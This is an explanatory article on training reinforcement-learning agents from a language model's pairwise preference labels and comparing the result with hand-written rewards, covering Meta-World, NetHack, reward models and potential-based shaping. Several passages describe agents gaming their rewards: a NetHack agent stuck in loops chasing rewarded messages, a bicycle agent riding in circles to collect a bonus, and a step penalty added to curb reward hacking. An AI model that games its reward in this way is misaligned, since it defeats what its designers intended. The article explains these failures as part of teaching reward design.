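# Rewards from a Language Model's Comparison of Observations, Compared with Hand-Written Rewards

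## Hand-written rewards and the idea of letting a model judge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program receives a number, the reward, that measures how well each step went, and it gradually changes its behavior to collect more reward. In most research, people write the code that computes this number. Since about 2023, some researchers have instead used a pretrained language model or a vision-language model, which accepts images and text together. They show the model two moments from the program's attempts, ask which is closer to the goal, and turn many such answers into a reward.

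### Sweeping a cube into a hole

In the Sweep Into task, a simulated robot arm has to sweep a small cube across a table into a hole. The task belongs to Meta-World, a set of 50 manipulation tasks that Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) introduced.

The agent is the program that controls the arm. At every time step it receives an observation, which is a list of 39 numbers. Eighteen give the gripper's position, how far open it is, and the position and orientation of up to two objects. Another eighteen give the same measurements from the previous step, and the last three give the location of the goal. The agent responds with an action made up of four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to set the force of its fingers. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, in practice a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. An episode is one attempt at the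 task, and it lasted 500 steps in the experiments of Yu and colleagues.

After each action the agent receives a reward, r. What it learns to maximize is the return, the sum of all rewards in the episode with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ was 0.99 in the Meta-World experiments, so a reward 200 steps away counts about 13 percent as much as the same reward now. The agent learns what the task is only from the reward and the three numbers that locate the goal.

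The simplest reward for Sweep Into is sparse: 1 when the cube is at the hole, 0 otherwise. It takes one line of code and matches the goal exactly. But as Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) explain in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, almost everywhere such a reward gives the learning algorithm no gradient, meaning no direction in which to improve. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. If no episode ends with the cube in the hole, every return is zero, and an episode in which the gripper pushed the cube to the edge of the hole counts the same as one in which the arm waved in the air. Even after a first lucky success, the algorithm still has to work out which of several hundred actions caused it.

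A dense reward also pays for partial progress. In simplified notation, the one that Yu and colleagues published for Sweep Into is:

- reward = 10, if the cube is within 5 cm of the hole
- reward = 2 × cage + 2 × H(cage, near), otherwise

The term "near" lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the cube approaches the hole, on a scale that depends on how far away the cube started. The term "cage" also lies between 0 and 1 and measures the grip. Up to about half of it comes from lining up the two finger pads around the cube. Once the alignment is almost perfect (above 0.97), closing the gripper adds the rest. H is the Hamacher product, ab/(a + b − ab), which is high only when both inputs are high. For example, 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.82, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.10. The reward therefore rises a little at almost every stage as the gripper approaches the cube, surrounds it, closes and drags it toward the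 hole. It is at most 4 along the way and then jumps to 10.

The designers had to choose every part of this reward, including whether to count the grip, the three tolerances between 1 and 5 cm, and how to weight the parts against each other. The reward for another task, moving a puck between two bins, contains a pair of invisible funnel-shaped surfaces that keep the gripper from hitting the bins' sides, and the reward for placing a puck on a shelf subtracts points to discourage collisions. Yu and colleagues also had to keep all 50 rewards on a similar scale, because an agent that learns several tasks at once will otherwise favor tasks with larger rewards.

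Even experts can write rewards that are hard to learn from. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-World+* that the benchmark has had two sets of dense rewards, and that the newer set replaced the older without clear documentation. Experts wrote both sets for the same robot and tasks. For a pick-and-place task, the older reward starts slightly below zero and climbs to about 1,200 per step, while the newer one runs from 0 to 10. When they trained the same multi-task algorithms on both sets, every algorithm did better on the newer. On a group of ten tasks, PaCo's success rate rose from 26.2 to 73.6 percent, and Soft Modularization's from 71.4 to 84.9 percent. The effect may be particular to agents that learn many tasks together, since the likely cause is the mismatch of scales, and one of the two meta-learning methods they tried showed no difference.

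The second problem with hand-written rewards is that they need measurements that can be hard to get outside a simulator. The formula for Sweep Into uses the exact coordinates of the cube, the hole and both finger pads, which are readily available in simulation. On a physical robot, somebody has to add sensors or tracking software first, and Yu and colleagues note that object poses are often not directly available there. Soft materials make the problem worse. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, give the example of folding cloth, where a reward in code has to track many separate points on the fabric, and the relevant points can change from one fold to the next.

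### People as judges, and then models

For many tasks, good behavior is far easier to recognize than to define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017) describes a system that relies on this difference. The system showed a person pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and the person picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to assign numbers to observations so that the preferred clips had higher totals. Its training used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. The agent then trained on those numbers with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, while the person kept comparing new clips. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores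 because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the most persuasive demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behavior for which nobody had a reward, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

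This was cheap for its time. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in minimum-wage labor, compared with $25 for computing. But people have to repeat the work for every new task, and they have to keep labeling while the agent learns. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model fitted the agent's early, clumsy behavior and failed later on. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

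A model that gives the preference labels removes that constraint, which was much of its appeal. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 comparisons per training run on Sweep Into. A person taking three to five seconds per comparison would need 17 to 28 hours to label that many, and the experiment had five runs. In the system of Zheng and colleagues, a language model on a single graphics processor labels roughly 810,000 short text descriptions of NetHack play during a run of about 20 hours, more than a team of contractors could realistically label in that time.

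Another attraction is that the model's existing knowledge lets it judge a task from a short description. Wang and colleagues described Sweep Into to their judge in one phrase, "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", and showed it pictures. Nobody had to define a grip, choose tolerances or extract coordinates for the reward, although the policy itself still learned from the 39 numbers rather than from images. The method assumes that the model can generalize to odd-looking simulated scenes and compare two images, and that the quality of a situation is visible in an image or a short sequence of them. A human judge mostly satisfies these assumptions without effort.

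### Where researchers have tried it

Most of the evidence comes from six simulated environments, and they differ a good deal in how hard their rewards are to write.

In the NetHack Learning Environment, an agent plays NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The agent receives a grid of symbols, the character's statistics and short text messages. The environment's built-in rewards include the in-game score, which rises as the player kills monsters, collects gold and descends deeper into the dungeon, and sparse rewards for particular achievements.

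Meta-World can supply a camera image as well as its 39-number observation. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) uses the image. Every task comes with both generations of dense reward and a separate check for success.

SoftGym simulates cloth, rope and water. An agent can receive either an image or the positions of the simulated material, which took 36 numbers to describe for the rope used by Wang and colleagues. SoftGym's hand-written rewards measure progress from the same internal state, which a real camera would not provide directly.

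MineDojo sets tasks in the block-building game Minecraft. The agent sees the world from the player's point of view and receives data such as its inventory. For tasks with a clear end, such as milking a cow, code checks the game's internal state to determine whether the agent has succeeded.

MiniWob consists of small web pages with simple tasks, such as ticking checkboxes or using an autocomplete field. The agent can read each page as HTML text. It receives a sparse reward at the end of the episode, based on whether it completed the task.

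In Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, the agent observes its earlier guesses and the colors that mark each letter as absent, misplaced or correct. Klissarov and colleagues use a list of 200 words. A reward for Wordle only has to compare each guess with the hidden word.

### Three yardsticks

The claim that a model's comparisons "match" a hand-written reward can mean several things. The most literal test compares the new agent with one trained on the hand-written reward itself. A narrower test keeps the whole comparison procedure and replaces only the judge. Code looks up the hand-written reward of both observations and marks the one with the higher reward as preferred. These are true-reward labels, which many papers call ground-truth preferences. A separate measure scores every agent at the end, whatever it trained on. Klissarov and colleagues use the success rate everywhere except in NetHack,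 where they use the in-game score.

If an agent does as well with a model's preference labels as with true-reward labels, which are the labels a perfect judge would give, the model's mistakes did little harm. But this test doesn't measure what is lost by using preference labels instead of the reward itself, since both sets of labels record which observation is better but not by how much. That loss can be large. In the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders, Christiano and colleagues found that agents with true-reward labels never caught up with agents trained on the game's own reward. In Seaquest they caught up eventually, but more slowly. Preference labels can also help. In the robotics tasks, agents trained with 1,400 true-reward labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model assigned some reward to each of the steps that usually lead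 to high reward.

Matching an agent that trained on the hand-written reward is a stronger result, but how much stronger depends on which hand-written reward was used. A method with 50 percent success on the ten-task group would beat PaCo trained on the older Meta-World rewards but lose clearly to PaCo trained on the newer ones. The choice of reward also matters when the reward is sparse. Meta-World's success check can serve as a sparse reward, but an agent trained on it can still fail that same check because it never reaches a first success to learn from.

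The scoring measure can favor one method over another. Wang and colleagues score their three SoftGym tasks, and a fourth in which a cart balances a pole, by the return under the hand-written reward. This favors an agent trained on that reward and gives no credit for another good way of doing the task. For Meta-World they use the success rate, consistent with Yu and colleagues' warning that reward values do not directly show how successful a policy is. Wang and colleagues describe true-reward labels as a theoretical upper bound on performance, yet on the Meta-World task Sweep Into, the agent trained with the vision-language model's labels succeeded more often than the one trained with true-reward labels. They suspect the reward's grip term is the cause, since a cube can go into a hole without being grasped.

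## From two observations to a reward, step by step

Systems that use a model as the judge mostly keep the routine of Christiano and colleagues. They collect preference labels, train a reward model on them, and train the agent on the reward model's output, but they differ in how they carry out each step. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) applies this routine to text messages from NetHack, and RL-VLM-F (Wang and colleagues) applies it to camera images. Zheng and colleagues later reworked Motif into ONI, which collects its labels while the agent is playing.

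### Choosing the pairs

In RL-VLM-F, the program saves a camera image at every step of the agent's practice. On the Meta-World tasks, it stops every 4,000 steps to send the judge 40 random pairs of saved images, up to a total of 20,000 pairs. For folding cloth, Wang and colleagues had to use GPT-4V as the judge because Gemini-Pro did poorly, and GPT-4V's usage quota limited them to 500 pairs.

The images also need some preparation. For Meta-World, the researchers started the gripper close to the object, moved the camera to put the object near the center, and made the robot transparent in the simulator so that the judge could focus on the object. On a physical robot, somebody would have to erase the arm from every picture with editing software. This preparation is much less work than writing a reward with tolerances and grip terms, but people still have to supply more than a one-line goal.

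Motif compares observations by their text. NetHack prints a short message on about 10 to 20 percent of its screens, such as "The door opens" or "You kill the newt!", and Klissarov and colleagues used these messages as captions. The judge reads only the two messages, not the map or the character's statistics. The program drew 500,000 pairs from roughly 10 million saved observations. In 5 to 10 percent of pairs, the two messages were identical, for instance because both were empty, and the program recorded "no preference" without querying the judge.

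### Asking for a label

RL-VLM-F queries the judge twice about each pair. In the first call, the judge receives both images and three questions: what the first image shows, what the second shows, and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. It answers in free text. The second call includes the questions and the judge's answers but no images, and the judge must reply with a single number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and -1 if the answers are inconclusive or there is no difference. Only the goal description in the prompts changes from task to task.

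The separate analysis seems to help. When Wang and colleagues put nearly the same questions into one call, the trained agents did worse on three of four tasks. But the best prompt depends on the model. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried several prompts on 100 image pairs per task. On Sweep Into, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly 87 percent of the time whether it answered at once or analyzed the images first. GPT-4.1-nano was at chance when it answered at once and reached 81 percent after describing each image in turn. Phi-3.5, a small open model, needed a simpler question. On Minecraft images of an agent trying to milk a cow, it was right 83 to 90 percent of the time when it only had to answer yes or no, and 58 to 66 percent when "no difference" was also an option.

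Another reason to prefer a single call is that it takes less compute. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) have the judge describe what the images share, then how they differ with respect to the goal, and end with "the answer is" and the label. They picked the smallest open models that reliably kept to this format, which had 8 and 16 billion parameters.

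Motif also has the language model reason before it gives a label. A general instruction tells the model to act as an honest judge of NetHack play. The model then writes down what it knows about the game and its goal, analyzes each message, compares the two, and names the one more likely to bring progress, or neither. The default prompt adds a hint that good play means raising the score, for example by killing monsters, collecting gold and taking the stairs down. In one published example, the first message mentioned a staircase and an orcish helmet, and the second was "It's solid stone." Llama 2 reasonably chose the first, arguing that stairs offer a way deeper into the dungeon, although this staircase led up, and that the helmet might help in combat.

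Motif then searches this free text for the label with a regular expression, a pattern that tolerates small variations in wording. If the search fails, the program continues the conversation and asks for the answer in the exact format. If that also fails, it drops the pair. With most prompts, about 90 percent of the queries produced a usable label. The program stores the label with the two observations, so the judge's analysis affects the reward only through the final choice.

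### Learning a number for each observation

The reward model turns these labels into a number for each single observation. RL-VLM-F uses a small image network with four convolutional layers for Meta-World, and Motif uses a network that processes the message character by character.

The link between numbers and labels is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives observations a and b the rewards r(a) and r(b), the predicted probability that the judge prefers a is:

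P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The training loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice:

- loss = −log P(a over b), if the judge chose a
- loss = −log P(b over a), if the judge chose b

For "no preference", Motif and ONI split the label in half, as if the judge had cast half a vote for each observation:

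- loss = −½ log P(a over b) − ½ log P(b over a)

Suppose the reward model currently gives a reward of 1.2 to a and 0.2 to b. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers a is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731, which leaves 0.269 for b. The loss then depends on the label as follows:

| Judge's label | Loss | Effect of training on the difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a is better | 0.313 | widens it, with strength 0.269 |
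| b is better | 1.313 | narrows it, with strength 0.731 |
| no preference | 0.813 | narrows it, with strength 0.231 |

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a label changes the reward model. A label that contradicts the model changes it almost three times as strongly as one that agrees with it. A tie moves the two rewards closer together, because the loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.693, when they are equal.

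RL-VLM-F discards pairs without a preference. This loses some information, because the reward model could learn from a tie between an empty message and a bump into a wall that both matter equally little. The loss may be small with image judges, since two open models tested by Müller and Kudenko answered "no preference" in at most 7 percent of 10,000 comparisons per task. Chen and colleagues, whose network scores the change between two observations, instead merge "no difference" with "the first is better", so the network only has to learn whether the second observation is an improvement. In Motif, the automatic ties between identical messages have no effect, because the reward model reads only the message and so always gives both observations the same number.

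Since the formula uses only the difference between two rewards, adding 5 to every reward changes nothing, and a reward of zero has no special meaning. The size of the difference mainly reflects how consistent the labels are. If the judge prefers observations like a to observations like b 80 percent of the time, the loss is lowest when the difference is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. At 60 percent, it is lowest when the difference is 0.41, even if the real amount of progress between a and b is the same in both cases.

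Some errors therefore flatten the reward without reversing it. Müller and Kudenko showed their Meta-World judge, Ovis2, every pair of images in both orders, and it chose the second image in about 80 percent or more of the comparisons on each of four tasks. During training the order is random, so the better image comes second half the time. This bias then produces contradictory labels, which shrink the differences between rewards but do not favor the worse image. Müller and Kudenko suggest that this is why the mean absolute error, a loss designed for noisy labels, did no better than cross-entropy in their experiments.

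If the labels never contradict each other, the loss keeps falling as the difference between the two rewards grows, so the difference can grow without limit. RL-VLM-F prevents this by passing the output through the tanh function, which keeps every reward between -1 and 1. The difference then can't exceed 2, and the predicted probability can't exceed about 0.88. RL-VLM-F also trains three reward models from different starting points, a common way to make the result depend less on chance.

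The method can also use more than two observations. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), the judge ranks several images at once, and the Plackett-Luce model replaces Bradley-Terry. Plackett-Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best image, then the best of the rest, and so on. With two images, it gives the same formula as above. On Meta-World tasks, training policies on these rankings was as effective as training them on pairwise comparisons, including those of RL-VLM-F, so comparing only two images at a time does not seem to be a serious disadvantage.

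### Adjusting the reward before training

RL-VLM-F passes the reward model's output to the agent unchanged. Motif adjusts it first, and one of the adjustments turned out to be essential.

The program first normalizes the rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so without this step it might give every message a positive reward or every message a negative one, and the agent could then gain by making episodes longer or shorter. Normalizing also puts the rewards on a known scale, which makes it easier to choose their weight when the agent also receives the game's own reward.

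Next, the program applies a threshold that sets every reward below the median to zero, because Klissarov and colleagues expected an imperfect judge to produce a good deal of noise. The drawback is that the agent no longer receives any penalties. Messages about kicking the player's kitten and collapsing under a heavy load are among the lowest-ranked, but after thresholding they earn the same reward as a meaningless message.

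Finally, the program divides the reward by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. A message worth 1 the first time is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. The total never exceeds about 1.2, however often the message appears. Without this step, the reward would be the same every time, and an agent could accumulate a large total by producing the same message repeatedly.

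That is roughly what happened when Klissarov and colleagues removed the count. Their judge favored messages about armor and weapons, which make a NetHack character stronger, but in this version of the game the agent had no action for using them. It ended up in endless loops, pursuing things it could not do, and training failed. Other changes to the threshold and the exponent made little difference. Zheng and colleagues found that a reward based on the similarity between words in the message and in the goal also depended on the count. Without it, the success rate was zero on all three tasks they tried. Some of these systems' performance on NetHack must therefore come from a rule that people wrote, not from the judge's knowledge of the game.

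When the agent also receives a sparse reward for success, the learned reward should not outweigh it. Müller and Kudenko map the reward model's output to the range from 0 to 0.9, below the success reward of 1, and reward the agent for changes in the resulting value rather than for the value itself.

### Labeling before training or during it

Motif finishes all its labeling before the agent starts to learn. Klissarov and colleagues first trained other agents on the in-game score in ten separate runs of a billion steps each, saving 100 episodes every 100 million steps. They then had the judge label pairs from this collection, trained the reward model on the labels, and kept it fixed.

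This offline approach is simple, and it lets researchers reuse the collection. To get an agent that looks for gold instead of fights, they changed the hint in the prompt and had the judge relabel the same 500,000 pairs. Fewer pairs would probably have been enough, since performance barely fell when they cut the collection to around 100,000 pairs and collapsed only at a few tens of thousands.

The weakness is that recording a varied collection of play requires a reasonably capable agent, and training such an agent usually requires a reward it can learn from, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Motif's recordings came from agents trained on the hand-written score, so even an agent that never receives the score during its own training benefits from it indirectly. A fixed collection may also lack situations that only a better player reaches. Christiano and colleagues had this problem when they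 gathered all their human comparisons at the start.

RL-VLM-F avoids both problems by labeling the agent's own experience as it accumulates. The agent practices for a while with the current reward model. The judge then labels a new batch of pairs, the reward model trains on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats. The first images show nearly random movement, but the images become better material for comparison as the agent improves.

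RL-VLM-F trains its agent with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that keeps past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them many times. Each step is stored with the reward the agent received at the time, which becomes outdated when the reward model is updated. RL-VLM-F therefore recalculates the reward of every step in the buffer after each update, so that the agent doesn't learn from a mixture of old and new rewards. Müller and Kudenko do the same, but they caution that a reward that changes so often may still slow the agent's learning.

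ONI runs these steps in parallel, with the game and the agent on one machine and the judge on another. It sends messages to the judge in batches and trains the reward model on whatever labels have come back, so the agent never waits for the judge. Because the mean and standard deviation of the rewards keep shifting, ONI estimates both continuously from the agent's experience.

Whether this works can depend on how the system samples messages. Zheng and colleagues tried removing duplicates from the list of messages before drawing pairs. The list leveled off at about 70,000 different messages, and the agent failed to learn. It learned normally when they left the duplicates in. Their explanation is that the agent sees the blank message constantly, but in the shortened list it was drawn no more often than a rare message, so the reward model had too few labels for the messages that mattered most.

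### Why the judge does not score every step

In principle, a system could do without a reward model by having the judge compare each observation with an earlier one and rewarding the agent based on the result. The first obstacle is speed. ONI runs 480 copies of NetHack at once and collects about 32,000 steps per second without any labeling, 30,000 with the judge running alongside, and 26,000 when a reward model trains as well. The reward model therefore slows collection only a little. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, is far slower, labeling only about 0.04 percent of the observations in a run of 2 billion steps. At that pace, labeling every step would take more than five years instead of 20 hours.

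Because many NetHack messages repeat, one version of ONI looks up each message in a table of existing labels and gives no reward for a message without a label. In this version, the judge marks single messages as helpful or unhelpful instead of comparing two. The table worked surprisingly well when labels were plentiful, but its performance dropped sharply when Zheng and colleagues kept only 1 percent of them. A version with a trained network kept performing well with the same few labels, because a network can also give sensible rewards to messages that resemble the labeled ones.

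Robot simulations involve far fewer steps, so direct queries are closer to practical. Chen and colleagues measured how long several open models take to compare two images on a single consumer graphics card. Phi-3.5 took 0.38 seconds and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 10.36. For a run of a million steps, one query per step would add more than four days with Phi-3.5 and about four months with Gemma 3. They instead label 50 pairs per 1,000 steps, which adds around five hours with Phi-3.5.

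In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents that received the judge's answers directly also performed worse than agents with a trained network. They attribute this to noise. A single answer may be wrong, but a network trained on thousands of answers evens out many of the mistakes. The judge, Phi-3.5, was not far above chance on several of the tasks, so the network's advantage might be smaller with a more accurate model.

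Beyond a certain point, extra labels seem to add little. Zheng and colleagues ran the judge on four graphics processors instead of one, which produced many more labels but no clear improvement in the agents. Müller and Kudenko compared batches of 5, 10, 20 and 40 labels on four Meta-World tasks. Batches of 5 gave the worst results, and the results for the other sizes were hard to tell apart. They settled on 20 labels every 4,000 steps, or 5,000 labels in a run of a million steps.

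## What theory says about replacing a hand-written reward

### What comparisons determine

Labels from the judge can't determine some properties of a reward, no matter how many there are. One is a constant added to every reward, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards being compared. Comparing clips of equal length doesn't reveal the constant either, since a constant of 5 adds 50 to the total for each ten-step clip and leaves the difference unchanged.

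*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes which rewards remain possible with unlimited data. In the most favorable case it covers, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and compare stretches of behavior of any length, including empty ones. These labels determine the reward of every possible step, including the additive constant, because an empty stretch has a return of zero and so fixes a point on the scale. Comparisons between two screenshots include no empty stretch, so they lack this fixed point.

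Skalse and colleagues also found that labels from a judge who sometimes errs can contain more information than labels from one who never does. If errors become rarer as the gap between two options grows, the frequency of errors reveals the size of the gap. Perfect labels reveal only the order, which may not be enough to find the best policy. Suppose an agent can choose between getting observation B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. A perfect judge would give the same labels whether the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3. The coin flip averages 1.5 in both cases, so it is better than B in the first and worse in the second.

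The sizes of the reward gaps also depend on what the researchers assume about errors. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because they make some mistakes however obvious the difference is. Under that assumption, an 80 percent preference for one option implies a reward gap of 1.61, instead of 1.39 without it, and a 95 percent preference implies an infinite gap instead of 2.94. The link between consistency and size is even less certain when a model is the judge, because its choices may be consistent for a trivial change that is easy to see and inconsistent for an important one that is partly hidden.

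### When an added constant changes behavior

The missing constant doesn't change which policy is best if every episode has the same length. In a 500-step Meta-World episode with a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises the return by about 99, whatever the agent does.

If an episode can end early, a constant added to the reward at every step can change how long the agent should keep going. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks for reward-learning algorithms, includes a pair of tasks that isolate this effect. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. The reward is +1 per step in one task, so the agent should keep going, and −1 per step in the other, so it should stop at once. The two rewards differ only by a constant of 2. A judge comparing single observations would have no preference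 in either task, so its labels would not show which behavior is right.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) attributes reward bias to the implicit reward of zero that an agent receives when an episode ends. An agent with positive rewards avoids finishing, even when finishing is the task, and an agent with negative rewards tries to end the episode as soon as possible.

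This bias can also make a poor reward look good. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning rewards and policies, has a warning against episodes of variable length, with CartPole as an example. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. Any positive constant reward at each step would encourage balancing, so success on CartPole may have little to do with the judge.

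To avoid such hints, Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their experiments. When a simulated robot fell over, the episode continued, and the underlying reward included a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a method for imitating expert demonstrations, keeps early endings but learns a reward for the state after the end, as if the agent stayed there forever.

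### Rewarding the change in a score

Another remedy is to reward the agent for improving its situation instead of for being in a good one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved when such a reward is safe to add. Their theorem concerns states, meaning complete descriptions of the environment at one moment, and a potential Φ, which can be any function that gives each state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the program adds this amount to its reward:

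F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential and any environment. Without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change with this guarantee is multiplying the reward by a positive number. A reward model's score for an observation can serve as the potential if the state determines what the agent observes.

The proof comes down to cancellation. After the first step, the agent receives γΦ(s₁) for arriving in s₁. On the next step it loses Φ(s₁) for leaving, which discounting turns into the same γΦ(s₁). Every potential between the first and the last cancels in this way. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, an episode of T steps with an original return of G then has the return:

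G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the starting state is the same for every policy. If the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, the term for the last state shrinks to zero, so the best policy depends only on the original return. Going in circles earns nothing extra, which other bonuses don't guarantee. In a well-known 1998 case, an agent that was supposed to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the same bonus over and over.

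To see the difference, suppose an agent is one step away from a goal. The reward model gives its current observation a score of 2 and the goal a score of 3, entering the goal ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. The agent can stand still forever or enter the goal now:

| What the agent receives | Return for standing still | Return for entering the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 200 | 3 |
| Discounted change in score, with the goal at 3 | −2 | 0.97 |
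| Discounted change in score, with the goal at 0 | −2 | −2 |
| The same, plus 1 for success | −2 | −1 |
| Plain change in score, without γ | 0 | 1 |

If the program gives the score itself as the reward, the agent gets the most reward by staying next to the goal, even though the reward model ranks the two observations correctly. If the reward is instead the discounted change in score, standing still gives −0.02 per step (0.99 × 2 − 2), and entering the goal gives 0.97 (0.99 × 3 − 2).

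Subtracting a constant from the score could also fix this, but the right constant is hard to choose. If the program subtracts 2.5, standing still earns −50 and entering the goal earns 0.5. But suppose the agent could also fall into a pit that has a score of 0 and ends the episode. Falling in would earn −2.5. If the agent needed seven more steps at a score of 2 before it could enter the goal, that route would earn about −2.9, so the agent would do better by falling into the pit.

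The 0.97 in the table breaks one of the theorem's conditions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the potential must be zero in the state where an episode ends. Otherwise the return keeps the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on where the agent ends up. In one example, an agent can finish in a state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shaped return is about 110 for the first state and 990 for the second, so the agent learns to prefer the state with no reward.

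The same rule applies when a time limit ends the episode. It matters more in short episodes, because the leftover term has a weight of about 0.67 after 40 steps but only 0.007 after 500. Episodes in the rope-straightening task that Chen and colleagues used last 40 steps.

With the goal's potential set to zero, standing still and entering the goal both return −2. This is correct, because the theorem guarantees only that adding the score won't change which policies are best under an existing reward, and here there is no existing reward. The guarantee therefore applies when a learned score is added to a hand-written reward, but not when it replaces one. Müller and Kudenko's system, for example, is covered because it keeps a sparse reward for success. If the learned score is the only reward and the program follows the theorem exactly, every policy has the same return and the agent has nothing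 to learn.

The plain change in score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), avoids this deadlock by leaving out the discount factor. It equals F plus 0.01 × Φ(s′). Over an episode, these changes add up to a hundredth of the score at every step, minus the starting score once, and the final score counts as if the agent kept receiving it forever. In the example, entering the goal counts as a score of 3 forever, which is worth more than a score of 2 forever. This removes the reason to loiter, but it makes the learned score the objective, so a wrong score can lead to a wrong policy.

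In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change while the agent learns, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). This extension is useful for systems that retrain the reward model during practice. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, and how fast the agent finds that policy still depends on the potential, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

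### A test with error-prone language models

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, tested the plain change in score as an agent's main reward. They used three simulated control tasks and three grid worlds, where an agent must reach a target behind zero, one or two locked doors. For each task, a program drew pairs of consecutive states and described them in words, and a language model judged whether moving from the first to the second was a good transition. The researchers collected 2,500 to 6,000 labels for each grid world and 1,000 for each control task, then trained a reward model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. One group of agents received the reward model's normalized score, and the other received the change in score from one step to the next.

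The language models, all from 2023 or 2024, differed widely in accuracy. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 pairs that each model ordered correctly, followed by the percentage for the reward model trained on its labels.

| Judge | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69 / 77 | 54 / 55 | 58 / 66 |
| Mixtral | 76 / 89 | 65 / 74 | 60 / 66 |
| Llama-3 70B | 93 / 98 | 89 / 97 | 90 / 96 |
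| GPT-4 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 98 | 99 / 99 |

The reward model was never less accurate than its judge and usually more so, since it evens out some of the errors.

In the grid worlds, when the labels came from GPT-4, Llama-3 70B or a program with the true order, agents that received the change in score learned fastest and reached the highest returns. They did at least as well as agents trained on the hand-written reward, which was sparse and was larger when the agent reached the target sooner. When Mixtral or Llama-3 8B supplied the labels, no agent learned to get through the locked doors, whichever way the score was used. On the control tasks, the differences were mostly small. In Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, the change in score worked about as well as the carefully designed standard reward.

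The missing constant also affected the results. In most of the tasks, Lin and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty at every step to discourage reward hacking. For agents that receive the score itself, choosing this penalty is the same as choosing the constant that the labels leave open. When they varied the penalty in the grid world with one locked door, many values kept these agents from learning the task, while agents that received the change in score did similarly well with all of them. For agents that received the change in score, an ordinary discount of 0.99 could also replace the penalty.

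Lin and colleagues give another reason to use the change in score as the reward. They prove that as a judge's answers about two states approach an even split, the loss pushes the two scores together. The agent then gets almost no reward for moving between states the judge is unsure about. If the reward were the score itself, the agent would still receive the full score in both states, whether or not that score meant anything.

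The researchers asked Mixtral about each pair of observations five times. Agents trained on the change in score then learned faster than with a single answer, and they reached the highest returns in all four tasks where the researchers tried this. In a simulation of the grid world with two locked doors, labels that were only 60 percent accurate led to nearly optimal returns when each pair had ten labels, but to returns of about zero when each pair had one. However, the simulation inserted errors at random, separately in each copy of the labels, while a real language model may repeat the same mistake in all ten.

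### Random and systematic errors

The difference between these two kinds of error is easy to derive. Suppose a judge would choose observation a over b with probability p, but a random flip reverses each label with probability ε. The label then favors a with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

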